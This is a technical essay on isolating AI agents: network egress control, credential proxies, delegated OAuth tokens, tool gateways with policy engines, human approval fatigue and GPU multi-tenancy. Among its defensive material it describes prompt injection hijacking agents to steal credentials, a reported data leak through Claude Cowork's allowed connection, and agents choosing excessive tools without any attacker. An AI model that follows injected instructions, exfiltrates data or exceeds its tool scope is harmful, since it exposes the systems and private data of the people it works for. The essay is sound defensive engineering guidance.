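The script that reads `errors.csv` can run without network access if its libraries are already installed. Podala Narasimha gives code sandboxes no external access by default, which is the safest choice for any task whose inputs are known in advance. But Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* points out that many jobs are impractical without a network, since an agent may need to copy a project, install a library or upload its result.

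Vercel suggests installing libraries during a trusted setup phase and removing access to the package registry before any generated code runs. Tensorlake makes this easier by letting customers change a running sandbox's network rules. Once access is removed, the agent can't install a library it finds it needs partway through the task. Setup should finish before any private data enters the sandbox, because the network is more open during setup.

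An internal mirror, a company server with copies of approved packages, lets the agent install libraries at any time without contacting the internet. The company has to choose and update the packages, and an agent that needs an unusual one must wait for somebody to add it. Some mirrors avoid this wait by fetching missing packages automatically, but they then send requests to the internet on the agent's behalf. Mirrors help little with web research, because nobody can copy every page an agent might want.

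For live web pages, an *inspecting proxy* decrypts each request, checks its contents and encrypts it again before sending it on. It can let the agent read pages but refuse uploads, which a filter on domain names can't do. Claude Code's built-in proxy filters only by domain name, and Anthropic notes that it doesn't otherwise inspect traffic.

Inspection requires the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate, so it breaks programs that accept only the website's own certificate. Proxies designed for web traffic also need special arrangements for other kinds of traffic. Docker's proxy, for example, requires a separate rule for SSH, a common way to log in to other machines. The proxy can read everything it decrypts, including passwords, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. Inspection reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it, because even a request to read a page sends some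 information out.

The remaining option is to allow a list of approved sites and have a person decide on any others. When Claude Code tries to reach an unlisted site, the sandbox blocks the connection and the user can refuse it, allow it once or allow it permanently. NVIDIA's red team objects to permanent approval because a later attack could exploit a permission granted for a good reason. It wants the user to decide each time.

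Requiring a new decision each time interrupts people more often, so the allowlist has to cover routine work if people are to keep reading the requests. Approval also works poorly for unattended agents, which have to stop until somebody answers. NVIDIA recommends adding a company-wide list of forbidden sites that users can't override, which limits the damage from a careless approval.

A mirror or a setup phase is usually enough for coding. Web research is harder to protect, and the best arrangement is an inspecting proxy and an agent that has no private data. If a task needs both the open web and private data, Podala Narasimha would require a person's approval as well as the proxy.

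### The connection to the model provider

An agent that uses an outside company's model can't work without a connection to it, and that connection carries everything in the model's input. Podala Narasimha lists this connection among the risks that remain with all seven layers of the design in place.

The connection may also allow more than calls to the model. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, must connect to Anthropic's service, which can store files as well as run models. An outside researcher reported that data could leave through this allowed address. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside the agent's virtual machine that passes a request only if it carries the token issued for that session. The company put the proxy there because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

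Other teams can do the same by limiting what the agent may do at the provider as well as which address it may contact. In the checkout design, each agent's cloud identity can only call the model. This limit doesn't cover requests made with someone else's credentials, which would need a check like Anthropic's. The tool gateway can perform such a check if model calls pass through it, an option Podala Narasimha mentions. The agents' own policy would then not need to allow any outside destination.

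The large cloud providers also offer private connections to their model services, so the policy can name a private address instead of a public one. A private connection keeps the traffic off the public internet, but the provider still receives the same data. After that, only contracts and data residency rules govern what happens to it.

The most reliable way to protect information from the provider is to leave it out of the model's input. In the checkout design, the tools that read logs remove passwords, keys and personal details before returning results, and the tool servers keep the credentials out of the agent's view. Removing details can make a failure harder to diagnose, since the customer number missing from a log line may be the clue that explains it. A company that can't accept any disclosure has to run a model on its own machines, which means supplying the accelerators and using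 only models whose developers let customers run them.

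## Keeping credentials and tools outside the agent

A sandbox limits what a program can do on one machine, but it doesn't limit what someone can do elsewhere with a password or key from that machine. Suppose the `errors.csv` script runs in a flawless microVM that holds a key to the company's customer database. A hijacked agent can send the database an ordinary request without breaking out of the microVM, and the database will accept it because the key is valid. The network rules will also allow the request if the database is on the list of permitted destinations.

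Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the first design of the company's hosted agent service kept the agent's loop, the code it generated and its credentials in a single container, so a successful prompt injection could expose the credentials. Anyone who obtained them could start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions, but concluded that this relied on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, which might stop holding as models improved. They therefore moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

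NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* ranks the two measures the same way. Narrow permissions are still necessary because hiding a key prevents theft but not misuse. A hijacked agent can use the tool that holds the key to do anything the key permits.

### Identities in place of stored keys

*Workload identity* gives a running program a short-lived, verifiable identity in place of a stored password or key. On Kubernetes, the cluster issues a signed token for the pod's service account. The token expires soon and works only with the service it was made for. A cloud provider can verify the token and return temporary credentials for the cloud role that an administrator has linked to the account. The provider then logs which agent made each request.

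Podala Narasimha gives every agent and every kind of tool server its own service account. The platform team should control the links between these accounts and cloud roles, because an agent that could edit those links might widen its own permissions.

The sandbox for generated code gets no token, as in the hardened configuration, because a script that counts errors does not need to call Kubernetes.

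Other tasks do need a key, for example to download a private project. A *credential proxy* can add the key to a request after the request leaves the sandbox. Docker's *Credentials* describes how this works in Docker Sandboxes. A placeholder such as `proxy-managed` replaces the key in the setting that would normally contain it, so ordinary software that expects a value there still runs. When a request goes to the matching domain, the proxy on the developer's machine writes the real key into the request's header. *AI agent security sees Red Hat layer masked keys and sandboxes* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Red Hat also masks credentials and gives each agent its own identity.

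For custom tools, Anthropic uses a proxy that receives a session token, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service. For Git, the software that sets up the sandbox uses the repository's token to clone the repository and configure later pushes and pulls, so the agent doesn't handle the token. The vault arrangement is stronger because the credential stays outside the sandbox. With the Git arrangement, it matters more that the token works for only one repository.

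### Acting for a user

A workload identity shows which agent is calling, but not whom it is working for. If a hundred employees share an agent and its tools check only the agent's identity, each employee can use all of the agent's permissions. This is the confused-deputy problem that Hardy found in Tymshare's compiler.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to other services. It defines how a program can trade one token for another at an *authorization server*, the service that issues tokens. The program can act for a user through *impersonation*, where the service receiving the token can't tell the program from the user, or through *delegation*, where the token identifies both. Delegation suits agents better because a tool can then allow only what both the agent and the user are permitted to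 do.

Suppose a support engineer asks an operations agent why payments are failing. The gateway sends the authorization server the engineer's token as the *subject token*, the agent's token as the *actor token*, and the name of the tool server that will receive the new token. The authorization server checks both tokens. If the engineer's token has a `may_act` field, which identifies a party allowed to act for the engineer, the server can check that this party is the agent. It then issues a token with the engineer in the `sub` field and the agent in the `act` field. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts for one minute.

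The tool server looks up what each of them may do:

| Requested action | Engineer may do it | Agent may do it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs in `prod-payments` | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Restart the checkout service | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read another team's logs | Yes | No | Refused |

The engineer can't use the agent's permission to restart the service, and a hijacked agent can't use the engineer's access to the other team's logs.

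The standard covers only how to obtain the token, so the tool server has to make this comparison itself. Podala Narasimha also describes an option for the Kubernetes API in which the agent makes a request under the user's name. Kubernetes then checks the user's permissions, so the gateway has to enforce the agent's own limits separately.

Short token lifetimes matter because an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels the engineer's login, a token the server has already issued may keep working until it expires.

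Work that passes through several agents is harder to check. A token can list earlier agents in nested `act` fields, but Jones and colleagues require tool servers to ignore those earlier agents when deciding access. Two Internet-Drafts, which are proposals rather than standards, address this problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a consistent way to represent agents that act for users. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for preserving and validating the whole chain. For now, a company that combines agents from different vendors can't assume that they record delegation in the same way.

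### The five jobs of a tool gateway

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where a tool server gives the model plain-language descriptions of its tools. Podala Narasimha puts a tool gateway between the agents and all these servers, and suggests agentgateway, an open-source Linux Foundation project. The tool servers, not the agents, hold the credentials for the systems they operate.

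The gateway first authenticates the agent by its workload identity and the user by their token, then carries out the token exchange.

Its second job is to authorise each call. It sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and details of the session to a *policy engine*, a program that evaluates written rules. The published policy refuses anything it doesn't explicitly allow. For an agent whose scope is `prod-payments`, it gives these results:

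| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `k8s_logs` in `prod-payments` | Allow |
| `k8s_logs` in another team's namespace | Refuse |
| `k8s_scale` to six copies in `prod-payments` | Hold for approval |
| `k8s_scale` to zero copies in `prod-payments` | Refuse |
| `k8s_scale` to six copies in another team's namespace | Refuse |
| `gitops_open_pr` in an approved repository | Allow |

A policy that checked only tool names would treat all three `k8s_scale` calls alike. The cluster's admission rules repeat the check for scaling to zero copies.

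The scaling rule refuses only requests to scale to zero copies. A cut from twenty copies to one goes to a person for review, and the reviewer needs to know how many are running now. The policy also evaluates each call separately, although the gateway sends it details of the session. For example, it can't detect whether text in a proposed change came from a private log.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested SEAgent, a system that labels each agent, tool and database, tracks how information moves among them across calls, and blocks forbidden paths or asks the user. No attack succeeded on their benchmarks, and the agents completed about as many tasks as without protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that uses a language model to plan which tools a task needs, lowered task success by up to 34%.

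This is the best measured support for enforcing such rules outside the model, since Podala Narasimha reports no measurements. But it doesn't cover everything a gateway must handle. Ji and colleagues assume that tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them, whereas Yang and colleagues found that agents chose excessive tools without any attacker.

The gateway's third job is to control which tool servers the agents can use. Podala Narasimha's design admits servers only from an internal registry, verifies signatures on their software, and rejects tools whose names could be confused with existing ones.

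The gateway's fourth job is to treat tool responses as untrusted. It can limit their size, remove formatting that attackers commonly use to hide instructions, and label their source so that the agent's software can present them as quoted data. Podala Narasimha considers these steps useful but not a security boundary, because a model may still follow instructions in quoted text.

Finally, the gateway logs every call and the decision it made on that call, and limits how often each agent can use each tool. The limits slow down an agent stuck in a loop, even if each of its calls is allowed.

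### Tying an approval to what runs

A tool's description affects when and how the model uses it, so changing the description can change the agent's behaviour even if the code stays the same. When someone approves a tool, the gateway computes a *hash* of its description and input format. A hash is a short value that changes if the text changes. If the server later presents different text, the gateway rejects or quarantines it until someone reviews the change.

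A matching hash doesn't show that the original description was safe or that the tool still behaves as described. For servers a company runs itself, signed software fixed to an exact version addresses the second problem. The operator of a remote service can change its code without changing its description, so the service should have less access.

The gateway uses the same technique for human approvals. When it holds a call, it shows the approver the requester's identity, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval applies only to the hash of that tool and those arguments, and it expires. An approval to restart the checkout service therefore can't authorise a restart of the payments database, or a second restart an hour later.

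### From alert to restart

In Podala Narasimha's checkout example, the request passes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | Where the decision lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner receives an alert about checkout errors, which carries its own service identity | No access decision yet |
| 2 | The planner asks the reader for a summary, and the reader requests logs and metrics | The policy engine allows reading in `prod-payments` |
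| 3 | The observability tools remove sensitive details, and the reader sends the planner a summary as quoted data | The planner's model chooses what to propose |
| 4 | The planner requests a restart | The policy engine requires approval, so the gateway holds the call |
| 5 | The gateway shows the call to the on-call engineer | The engineer approves it |
| 6 | The gateway forwards the call with an exchanged token | The authorization server decides whether to issue the token |
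| 7 | The Kubernetes tool server requests the restart | The API server checks the tool's role and the admission rules |

One trace links the alert, the approval and the API server's record of the change, so an investigator can reconstruct the whole sequence.

Podala Narasimha doesn't specify whose authority the exchanged token carries when an alert, rather than a user, starts the task. The alert's service identity is the better choice, with the engineer's approval recorded separately. If the token carried the engineer's authority, the agent's permissions would depend on who was on call.

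Only the engineer can tell whether a failing database is causing the errors. If it is, restarting the checkout service could make the incident worse.

### Two published deployments

NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace and a diagnostic system that InfoQ describes use many of these parts but treat credentials differently.

In NVIDIA's design, an employee's laptop only displays the agent's work. The agent runs in a separate company-managed virtual machine for each user. According to NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory*, companies can deploy the first phase today, which puts controls around the machine, including company login, a list of permitted destinations, human review before the agent changes other systems, and logging. The second phase adds a sandbox inside the machine, such as OpenShell, with centrally signed policies and a credential proxy. NVIDIA's *Reference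 Architecture* explains that the proxy rewrites the authorisation header on outgoing requests, so the agent never sees the real credentials.

NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* describes linked identities for the employee, the workspace, the agent and each tool call. A signed *delegation record*, which the employee can revoke, lists what the agent may do during one engagement, including the task, resources, tools, duration and type of approval. The record grants broader permission than the checkout design's approval of a single call, but it gives the company one place to see what it has authorised.

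The credential proxy is the most important difference between the phases. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* lists which protections should still work after an attacker takes over different parts of the system. If a prompt injection takes over the agent in the first phase, the network list, human review and the audit log remain. In the second phase, the proxy also keeps credentials away from the agent. The credentials can stay safe even if the attacker controls the workspace's operating system, but only if the company runs the proxy somewhere that system can't reach. A company that stops after the first phase should therefore give its agents very limited credentials.

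NVIDIA's documents explain the design in detail but report no attack tests or customer results. The list of surviving protections is based on engineering reasoning, and a company would have to test them on its own installation.

InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes a team that ran an agent to diagnose failures across networks, databases and applications. The team first ran several investigations in one long-lived pod, where an investigation that used too much memory disrupted the others. It then gave each investigation its own *Job*, a Kubernetes object that runs a program until it finishes. Starting a Job took two to five seconds, while an investigation took 90 seconds to 15 minutes.

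When each Job starts, HashiCorp's Vault, which stores and issues secrets, provides credentials that stop working when the Job ends. The sample Job has a time limit of 15 minutes. The team also limits simple investigations to eight rounds of reasoning and complex ones to fifteen. Podala Narasimha's checkout example lacks such limits, and these figures are a reasonable starting point.

Vault shortens how long a stolen credential works, but the credentials for four or five systems are still in the agent's container for the minutes it runs. NVIDIA's proxy protects credentials better during that time. The InfoQ team gave all investigations one shared Vault role because separate identities seemed too complicated. The team would now give each investigation its own identity from the start, so that it could trace credentials after an incident.

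The team expands the agent's permissions in four phases:

| Phase | What the agent may do | Main conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Diagnose incidents without showing the results to operators during the incident | 100 incidents, over 95% accuracy, no attempts at unsafe actions |
| Read-only assistance | Recommend a diagnosis | 150 incidents, over 90% agreement, over 80% acceptance with minimal edits |
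| Limited remediation | Make low-risk changes with approval | 100 changes, over 99% success, under 1% reversed, agreement of two managers |
| Autonomous | Resolve routine incidents alone | Final phase |

The agent moves back a phase if its accuracy over 30 days falls below 92%, if operators reverse more than 2% of its changes, or if it acts outside its permitted scope. The same code runs in every phase, and only the permissions change.

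Requiring evidence before granting permissions is sensible, but 100 changes are too few to support the last step. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 changes without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. The thresholds are also based on performance on ordinary incidents, so an agent could meet them all without encountering a hostile log line.

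InfoQ's article draws on operating experience, and its account of the memory problem is good evidence for separate Jobs. But it doesn't report how the agent scored against the thresholds or whether it reached the autonomous phase, so the trust model remains a proposal that other teams can adapt.

### Approval fatigue

All three designs depend at some point on a person reading a request before approving it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* argues that reflexive approval isn't a meaningful safety control.

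Claude Code users' approval rate for permission requests had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment from the same announcement is more informative. As Willison describes it, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Hyrax, a website that analysed the results, reports that 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

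Paid testers have less to lose than an engineer responsible for a live service, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The true rate for on-call engineers may be much higher than 13.6%, but it probably also declines over a long session.

Anthropic responded by making *auto mode* the default on most of its plans. In this mode, the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. This is a clear improvement for routine commands, but the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands in the test.

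Another response is to send people fewer requests. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. This lets people concentrate on the sensitive actions, but they never see one that the model mistakes for routine.

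People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans and infers that they read plans carefully. This inference is uncertain because plans also leave more room for disagreement than commands do, but it gives some support to Podala Narasimha's preference for pull requests, which present a whole change for review.

For the checkout agents, one approval for a production restart is a small burden. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* would require many more, because it calls for human review whenever an agent handles untrusted data. Almost any log could contain text from an outsider, so an engineer would have to review the reader agent's routine work as well as the restart. The engineer is more likely to stay attentive under Podala Narasimha's narrower rule. Podala Narasimha also proposes counting approvals per incident,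 which would show a team when requests are becoming too frequent to read.

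## Isolating workloads on GPUs and other accelerators

A company that runs a model on its own GPUs can still keep its agents away from the GPUs and their drivers, as the checkout design does with its remote model. The model server uses the GPUs, while the agents' tools and generated code run on ordinary machines and contact the server over the network.

Other agents need a GPU to run code they write themselves. An agent that helps with machine-learning research may write a training script, run it and change it after reading the results. Nobody has reviewed that script, and it has to control an expensive device that other tenants may be sharing.

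### Why a GPU is hard to isolate

A program uses a GPU through a *driver*, software that runs partly inside the kernel. The program sends many of its requests to the driver through `ioctl`, a system call that carries device-specific commands. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes `ioctl` as a source of many bugs in any kernel because it is so complex to implement. Blocking the call would cut the program off from the GPU, so the driver becomes part of the trusted computing base.

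GPUs also read and write the machine's main memory without going through the kernel (*direct memory access*). The protections that confine a program to its own memory don't apply to devices, so a separate piece of hardware, the IOMMU, limits what memory they can reach. Red Hat explains that when a virtual machine receives a GPU, the host uses the IOMMU to restrict the GPU to that virtual machine's memory.

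A GPU's memory may also still contain one tenant's data when the next tenant starts using it. GPUs in the same server often have fast direct links to one another, which Kubernetes network policies don't cover.

Red Hat recommends enforcing isolation in four places: the device, the links, the scheduler that assigns GPUs, and the software that divides a GPU among its users. It attributes most production failures in shared GPU systems to mismatches among these four rather than to hardware limits. Red Hat gives no figures to support this claim, but the link problems described below are consistent with it.

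### Four ways to share a GPU

With *time-slicing*, programs take turns on the whole GPU. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (MPS) lets several programs run at the same time by sending their work through one server. *Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) divides a GPU into up to seven hardware instances. *Passthrough* gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine.

| Method | Memory | Compute | Faults | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
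| Time-slicing | No guaranteed share | Programs take turns | Not isolated | Shared |
| MPS | Separate address spaces, but no guaranteed share by default | Programs run together | A fatal error can spread | Shared |
| MIG | Each instance has its own memory and cache | Each instance has its own compute units | Application failures stay in one instance | Shared |
| Passthrough | The tenant has all of it | The tenant has all of it | Separate from other tenants' GPUs | One in each virtual machine |

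Time-slicing and MPS keep a GPU busy, but neither is a good boundary between tenants. NVIDIA warns that an illegal memory access in one MPS program can affect the others and may force the GPU to reset. MPS is reasonable for several programs that belong to one agent, since they already succeed or fail together.

Panchal's *GPU Virtualization with MIG* compares MPS and MIG by generating videos on an 80 GB NVIDIA H100 GPU. When three copies of a medium-sized model started together under MPS, one ran out of memory and the other two finished. Two copies in separate MIG instances both finished in 6 minutes 50 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes for one copy on the whole GPU. A larger model needed up to 58 GB, so two copies couldn't run in separate MIG instances on the same card.

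These tests are small and concern memory use rather than attacks, but they illustrate the difference between pooled and reserved memory. Under MPS, one agent can use so much memory that another agent's job fails, while under MIG each agent can exhaust only its own share.

Panchal explains that one MIG GPU instance can contain several *compute instances*, which have separate compute units but share memory. An engineer could mistake these for fully isolated partitions. Different tenants should have separate GPU instances, because MIG divides memory at that level.

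The shared driver is MIG's main weakness. A flaw in it could affect every tenant on the card, however well the hardware separates them. An engineer can put each MIG instance in its own virtual machine, but the host still has to run the software that divides the GPU. MIG therefore suits teams within one company better than customers who run hostile code, for whom passthrough is safer.

### What seven MIG instances leave unused

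MIG divides a GPU's compute units into seven slices and its memory into eight. NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists the permitted combinations. On an 80 GB H100, the smallest is `1g.10gb`, which has one compute slice and one memory slice. The card can hold seven of them.

The next table compares seven of these instances with one that uses the whole card. The counts of *streaming multiprocessors*, the GPU's compute units, come from Panchal, and the other figures from NVIDIA.

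| Resource | Whole card | One small instance | Seven small instances | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 10 GB | 70 GB | 10 GB (12.5%) |
| Compute slices | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Streaming multiprocessors | 132 | 16 | 112 | 20 (15%) |
| Level 2 cache | All | One eighth | Seven eighths | One eighth |
| Copy engines, which move data | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Video decoders | 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Optical flow units, which track motion in video | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

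No eighth instance can use the remaining 10 GB because no compute slice is left. *MIG Partitioning, Placement Geometry, and Stranded Capacity* (Denneman, 2026) calls this stranded capacity and points out that a card with seven instances can look full in diagrams.

Counting slices also misses some unused compute. Panchal's slides describe seven small instances as using all the compute, but by the slides' own counts, these instances leave 20 of the 132 multiprocessors idle. Two `3g.40gb` instances use only six of the seven slices but have 60 multiprocessors each, so they leave 12 idle. Counting multiprocessors is therefore a better way to measure the compute MIG leaves unused.

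An operator can recover the unused memory by creating six `1g.10gb` instances and one `1g.20gb` instance, which together use all eight memory slices. One tenant then gets twice as much memory as each of the others.

Mixing instance sizes can prevent later instances from fitting, because MIG never moves an existing instance to make room for another. Denneman started seven virtual machines that each needed a `4g.40gb` instance, and each went to a different GPU. Half the memory on every GPU was still free, but a second `4g.40gb` instance couldn't fit because only three compute slices remained.

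Agents may ask for GPUs in an unpredictable order, so identical instances are easier to manage than instances of different sizes. NVIDIA suggests using seven instances for light work during the day and one large instance for training at night.

Denneman recommends time-sliced virtual GPUs for companies that don't need hard isolation, because time-slicing avoids these placement limits. For agents that run unreviewed code, MIG's separation is worth losing about an eighth of the memory.

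### Separating the links between GPUs

Giving two tenants different GPUs doesn't separate the links between those GPUs. On NVIDIA's HGX servers, eight GPUs sit on one board, and NVLink connects each of them to NVSwitch chips that let it exchange data with all the others. According to Red Hat, if these links aren't divided, GPUs assigned to different tenants can still communicate.

Some systems automatically turn off the link between two GPUs when they are assigned to different virtual machines. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (Denneman, 2026) describes this behavior in servers where a bridge joins a pair of A100 GPUs. Tenants who need several GPUs on an HGX server require a more flexible arrangement, because each tenant's own GPUs still have to communicate quickly.

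*Virtualizing NVIDIA HGX B200 GPUs with Open Source* (Yucesoy and Satzger, 2025) describes how the cloud company Ubicloud isolates groups of GPUs from each other. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software sets the routes through the NVSwitches and divides the GPUs into *partitions*. GPUs in the same partition can use the links at full speed, but they can't exchange traffic with GPUs in another partition.

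NVIDIA defines 15 possible partitions for the eight GPUs: one with all eight, two with four, four with two, and eight with one. Fabric Manager refuses to activate partitions that overlap. When a customer requests a virtual machine with four GPUs, Ubicloud's software takes these steps:

1. It finds a free partition of four GPUs and activates it.
2. Fabric Manager changes the routes through the switches.
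3. The software gives those four GPUs to the virtual machine and starts it.
4. When the virtual machine ends, the software deactivates the partition.

The third step depends on matching two numbering systems. Fabric Manager identifies a GPU by its *module ID*, while the host identifies it by its address on PCIe, the standard connection between a computer and its devices. Module IDs and PCIe addresses don't follow the same order. If the software confused them, a tenant could receive a GPU from outside its partition, so Yucesoy and Satzger advise looking up the match for each GPU.

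When tenants share a server, Fabric Manager also has to run where they can't change it, either on the host or in a separate service virtual machine. The driver in each tenant's virtual machine must match Fabric Manager's version exactly, so tenants can't update their drivers on their own schedule. A tenant with all eight GPUs can safely run its own copy of Fabric Manager, since no other tenant uses the switches.

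Links between GPUs can extend beyond one server. NVIDIA connects 72 GPUs in one rack of its GB200 system and uses a service called IMEX to control access whenever a GPU shares memory with another machine. A company with such a rack needs to include both IMEX and the partitions inside each server in its tenant boundaries.

The scheduler also needs information about the partitions. In an example from Red Hat, GPUs 0 to 3 share one set of links and GPUs 4 to 7 share another. A scheduler without this information may give one job GPUs 1 and 5, which can't communicate efficiently. Red Hat recommends labelling each GPU with its group and checking whether jobs receive GPUs from the right one.

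### Landon Clipp's GPU container service

Landon Clipp, an engineer who worked at the AI cloud company Lambda, built a service that runs customers' containers on shared GPU servers. KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service* (2026) describes the design, which combines most of the boundaries covered so far. Kata runs the containers in virtual machines, Fabric Manager runs in a trusted service virtual machine and separates the links between GPUs, and Cilium's network rules identify tenants by Kubernetes identity.

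The virtual machines use QEMU, an older and larger monitor than Firecracker. Yucesoy and Satzger's experience suggests why a GPU service might need it. They first tried Cloud Hypervisor. NVIDIA's monitoring tool showed a healthy B200 GPU inside the virtual machine, but CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, wouldn't start. CUDA required the GPU to sit behind a PCIe bridge, as it does on the host, and QEMU could reproduce that layout but Cloud Hypervisor couldn't.

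Clipp's eight-GPU virtual machines initially took more than 30 minutes to boot. Such a delay is a security problem because a company will be tempted to reuse an old virtual machine rather than wait for a clean one.

Linux engineers have traced such delays to the way the host maps GPU memory. Each GPU exposes large windows into its memory, which the host has to make available to the virtual machine. In a mailing-list exchange with Augustin (2025), Alex Williamson explained that older kernels processed each window in tiny pieces and repeated the work several times during a boot.

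On Williamson's test system, mapping one 32 GB window took about 8 million operations and one second. A B200 has a 256 GB window, so eight have 2 TB in total. At the same speed, mapping all eight once would take roughly a minute, and a boot maps them repeatedly. Yucesoy and Satzger saw boot delays of several minutes and, in extreme cases, over an hour. Red Hat's *Long Boot Times for VMs with GPUs in OpenShift Container Platform 4.19* reports boot times of 10 to 30 minutes.

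Williamson's patches let the kernel map memory in much larger pieces, which reduced the 8 million operations to 32 and the time to less than a millisecond. Augustin tested the patches on servers with H100 and A100 GPUs and found that the slowdown disappeared. Clipp reduced the boot time to minutes by using newer kernels, IOMMUFD (a newer Linux interface for managing the IOMMU), and *cold plugging*, which attaches the GPUs before the virtual machine starts.

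Yucesoy and Satzger recommend upgrading to QEMU 10.1 or later. As an alternative, they suggest a QEMU setting that avoids mapping the large windows directly, and they found that this setting had little or no measurable effect on most AI work. Engineers are still improving this part of QEMU, and a patch Yang Wencheng proposed in July 2026 would avoid some repeated mapping during a boot. A team should therefore time its own boots after each upgrade and not assume that a recent Linux system includes every fix.

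Clipp also found that NVIDIA's GPU Operator, the standard software for managing GPUs on Kubernetes, didn't work for this kind of shared service because it expected NVIDIA drivers on the host. Clipp scanned the PCIe layout instead to tell Kubernetes which GPUs were available. The Kata Containers guide to NVIDIA GPUs now uses GPU Operator 26.3.0 or later in a mode made for Kata, so a team starting today may need less custom software.

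### GPU support in gVisor and Kata

Clipp argues that gVisor doesn't work for GPU workloads. NVIDIA changes the commands that programs send to its driver and doesn't promise compatibility, so Google has to update gVisor for each driver release. Clipp adds that gVisor supports only a few GPUs.

gVisor's documentation confirms both limitations but shows that the conclusion is too broad. A component called nvproxy receives each GPU command from the sandbox, copies its contents and sends it to NVIDIA's driver on the host. It has to understand the exact format for every driver version, and it accepts only versions it recognises. But gVisor runs most CUDA programs without changes to them, including the AI framework PyTorch and large language models, with little loss of speed.

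Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* lists gVisor support on GKE as generally available for the H100, A100, L4 and T4, and in preview for the H200, B200 and GB200. These include many of the GPUs a company would rent for AI. Support is less certain outside GKE because nvproxy isn't integrated with NVIDIA's usual Kubernetes plugin.

With gVisor, GPU commands still reach the host's driver, unlike ordinary system calls. gVisor blocks commands it doesn't support, but a flaw in a supported command can still affect the host. It also doesn't check the memory areas used for direct memory access, so it adds no hardware isolation beyond what the driver provides. Its developers tell users to keep the driver up to date whether or not they use gVisor.

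gVisor still protects the rest of the kernel. A training script also opens files, starts programs and loads outside libraries, and the Sentry handles those requests as usual. This is a real improvement over an ordinary container with a GPU.

MIG is hard to combine with gVisor, which doesn't expose the device files that MIG mainly uses. Google Cloud also advises against time-sharing a GPU between gVisor pods because time-sharing doesn't fully isolate them. It therefore makes sense to give each gVisor sandbox a whole GPU.

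Kata runs NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine, while the host uses a simple driver that hands the GPU to the virtual machine. According to the Kata Containers guide, Kubernetes first allocates a GPU to the pod, then Kata looks up which GPU was allocated and starts QEMU with it attached. The guest kernel boots, and a small program loads NVIDIA's driver before the agent's container starts.

With Kata, a flaw in NVIDIA's driver threatens the guest kernel first, and an attacker would still have to escape the virtual machine. This is the strongest argument for Kata when customers run their own GPU code, and it doesn't depend on whether Google keeps gVisor up to date. A cloud company that must support new GPUs and drivers immediately also has the practical reasons Clipp gives. gVisor is a reasonable choice for a company running its own agents on GKE, where Google Cloud doesn't support GPUs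 in microVMs.

### AMD GPUs and Google TPUs

AMD's Instinct GPUs can use SR-IOV, a standard that makes one physical device appear to the host as several, so each virtual machine can receive its own share. Red Hat rates SR-IOV as separating drivers more completely than MIG, but with more overhead. AMD's links between GPUs, called xGMI, need the same attention as NVLink, because assigning separate devices doesn't divide the links.

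GKE supports gVisor on Google's TPUs from GKE version 1.31.3. Google Cloud lists the fourth to sixth generations as supported, so a customer with newer TPUs should check compatibility before relying on gVisor. As with NVIDIA's driver, gVisor doesn't protect against every flaw in the TPU driver.

### Confidential computing and attestation

*Confidential computing* protects the code and data inside a sandbox from the host, whereas the boundaries described so far protect the host and other tenants from that code. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory, so the cloud company's administrators can't read it, even though they control the machine. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

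According to Red Hat (2026), NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first GPU to offer this protection. NVIDIA kept it in the Blackwell generation and plans to include it in Rubin. A company can therefore put a valuable model or private medical records on a rented GPU without exposing them to the server's owner.

NVIDIA first supported one GPU per confidential virtual machine on Hopper, then added support for several on Blackwell, according to Superuser's report of a 2025 conference talk by NVIDIA engineer Zvonko Kaiser. The Kata Containers guide now lists support for several GPUs on both generations, but they protect the links between GPUs differently. On Hopper, one confidential virtual machine must take exclusive control of the server's NVSwitches. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, so the switches are no longer part of the trusted computing base.

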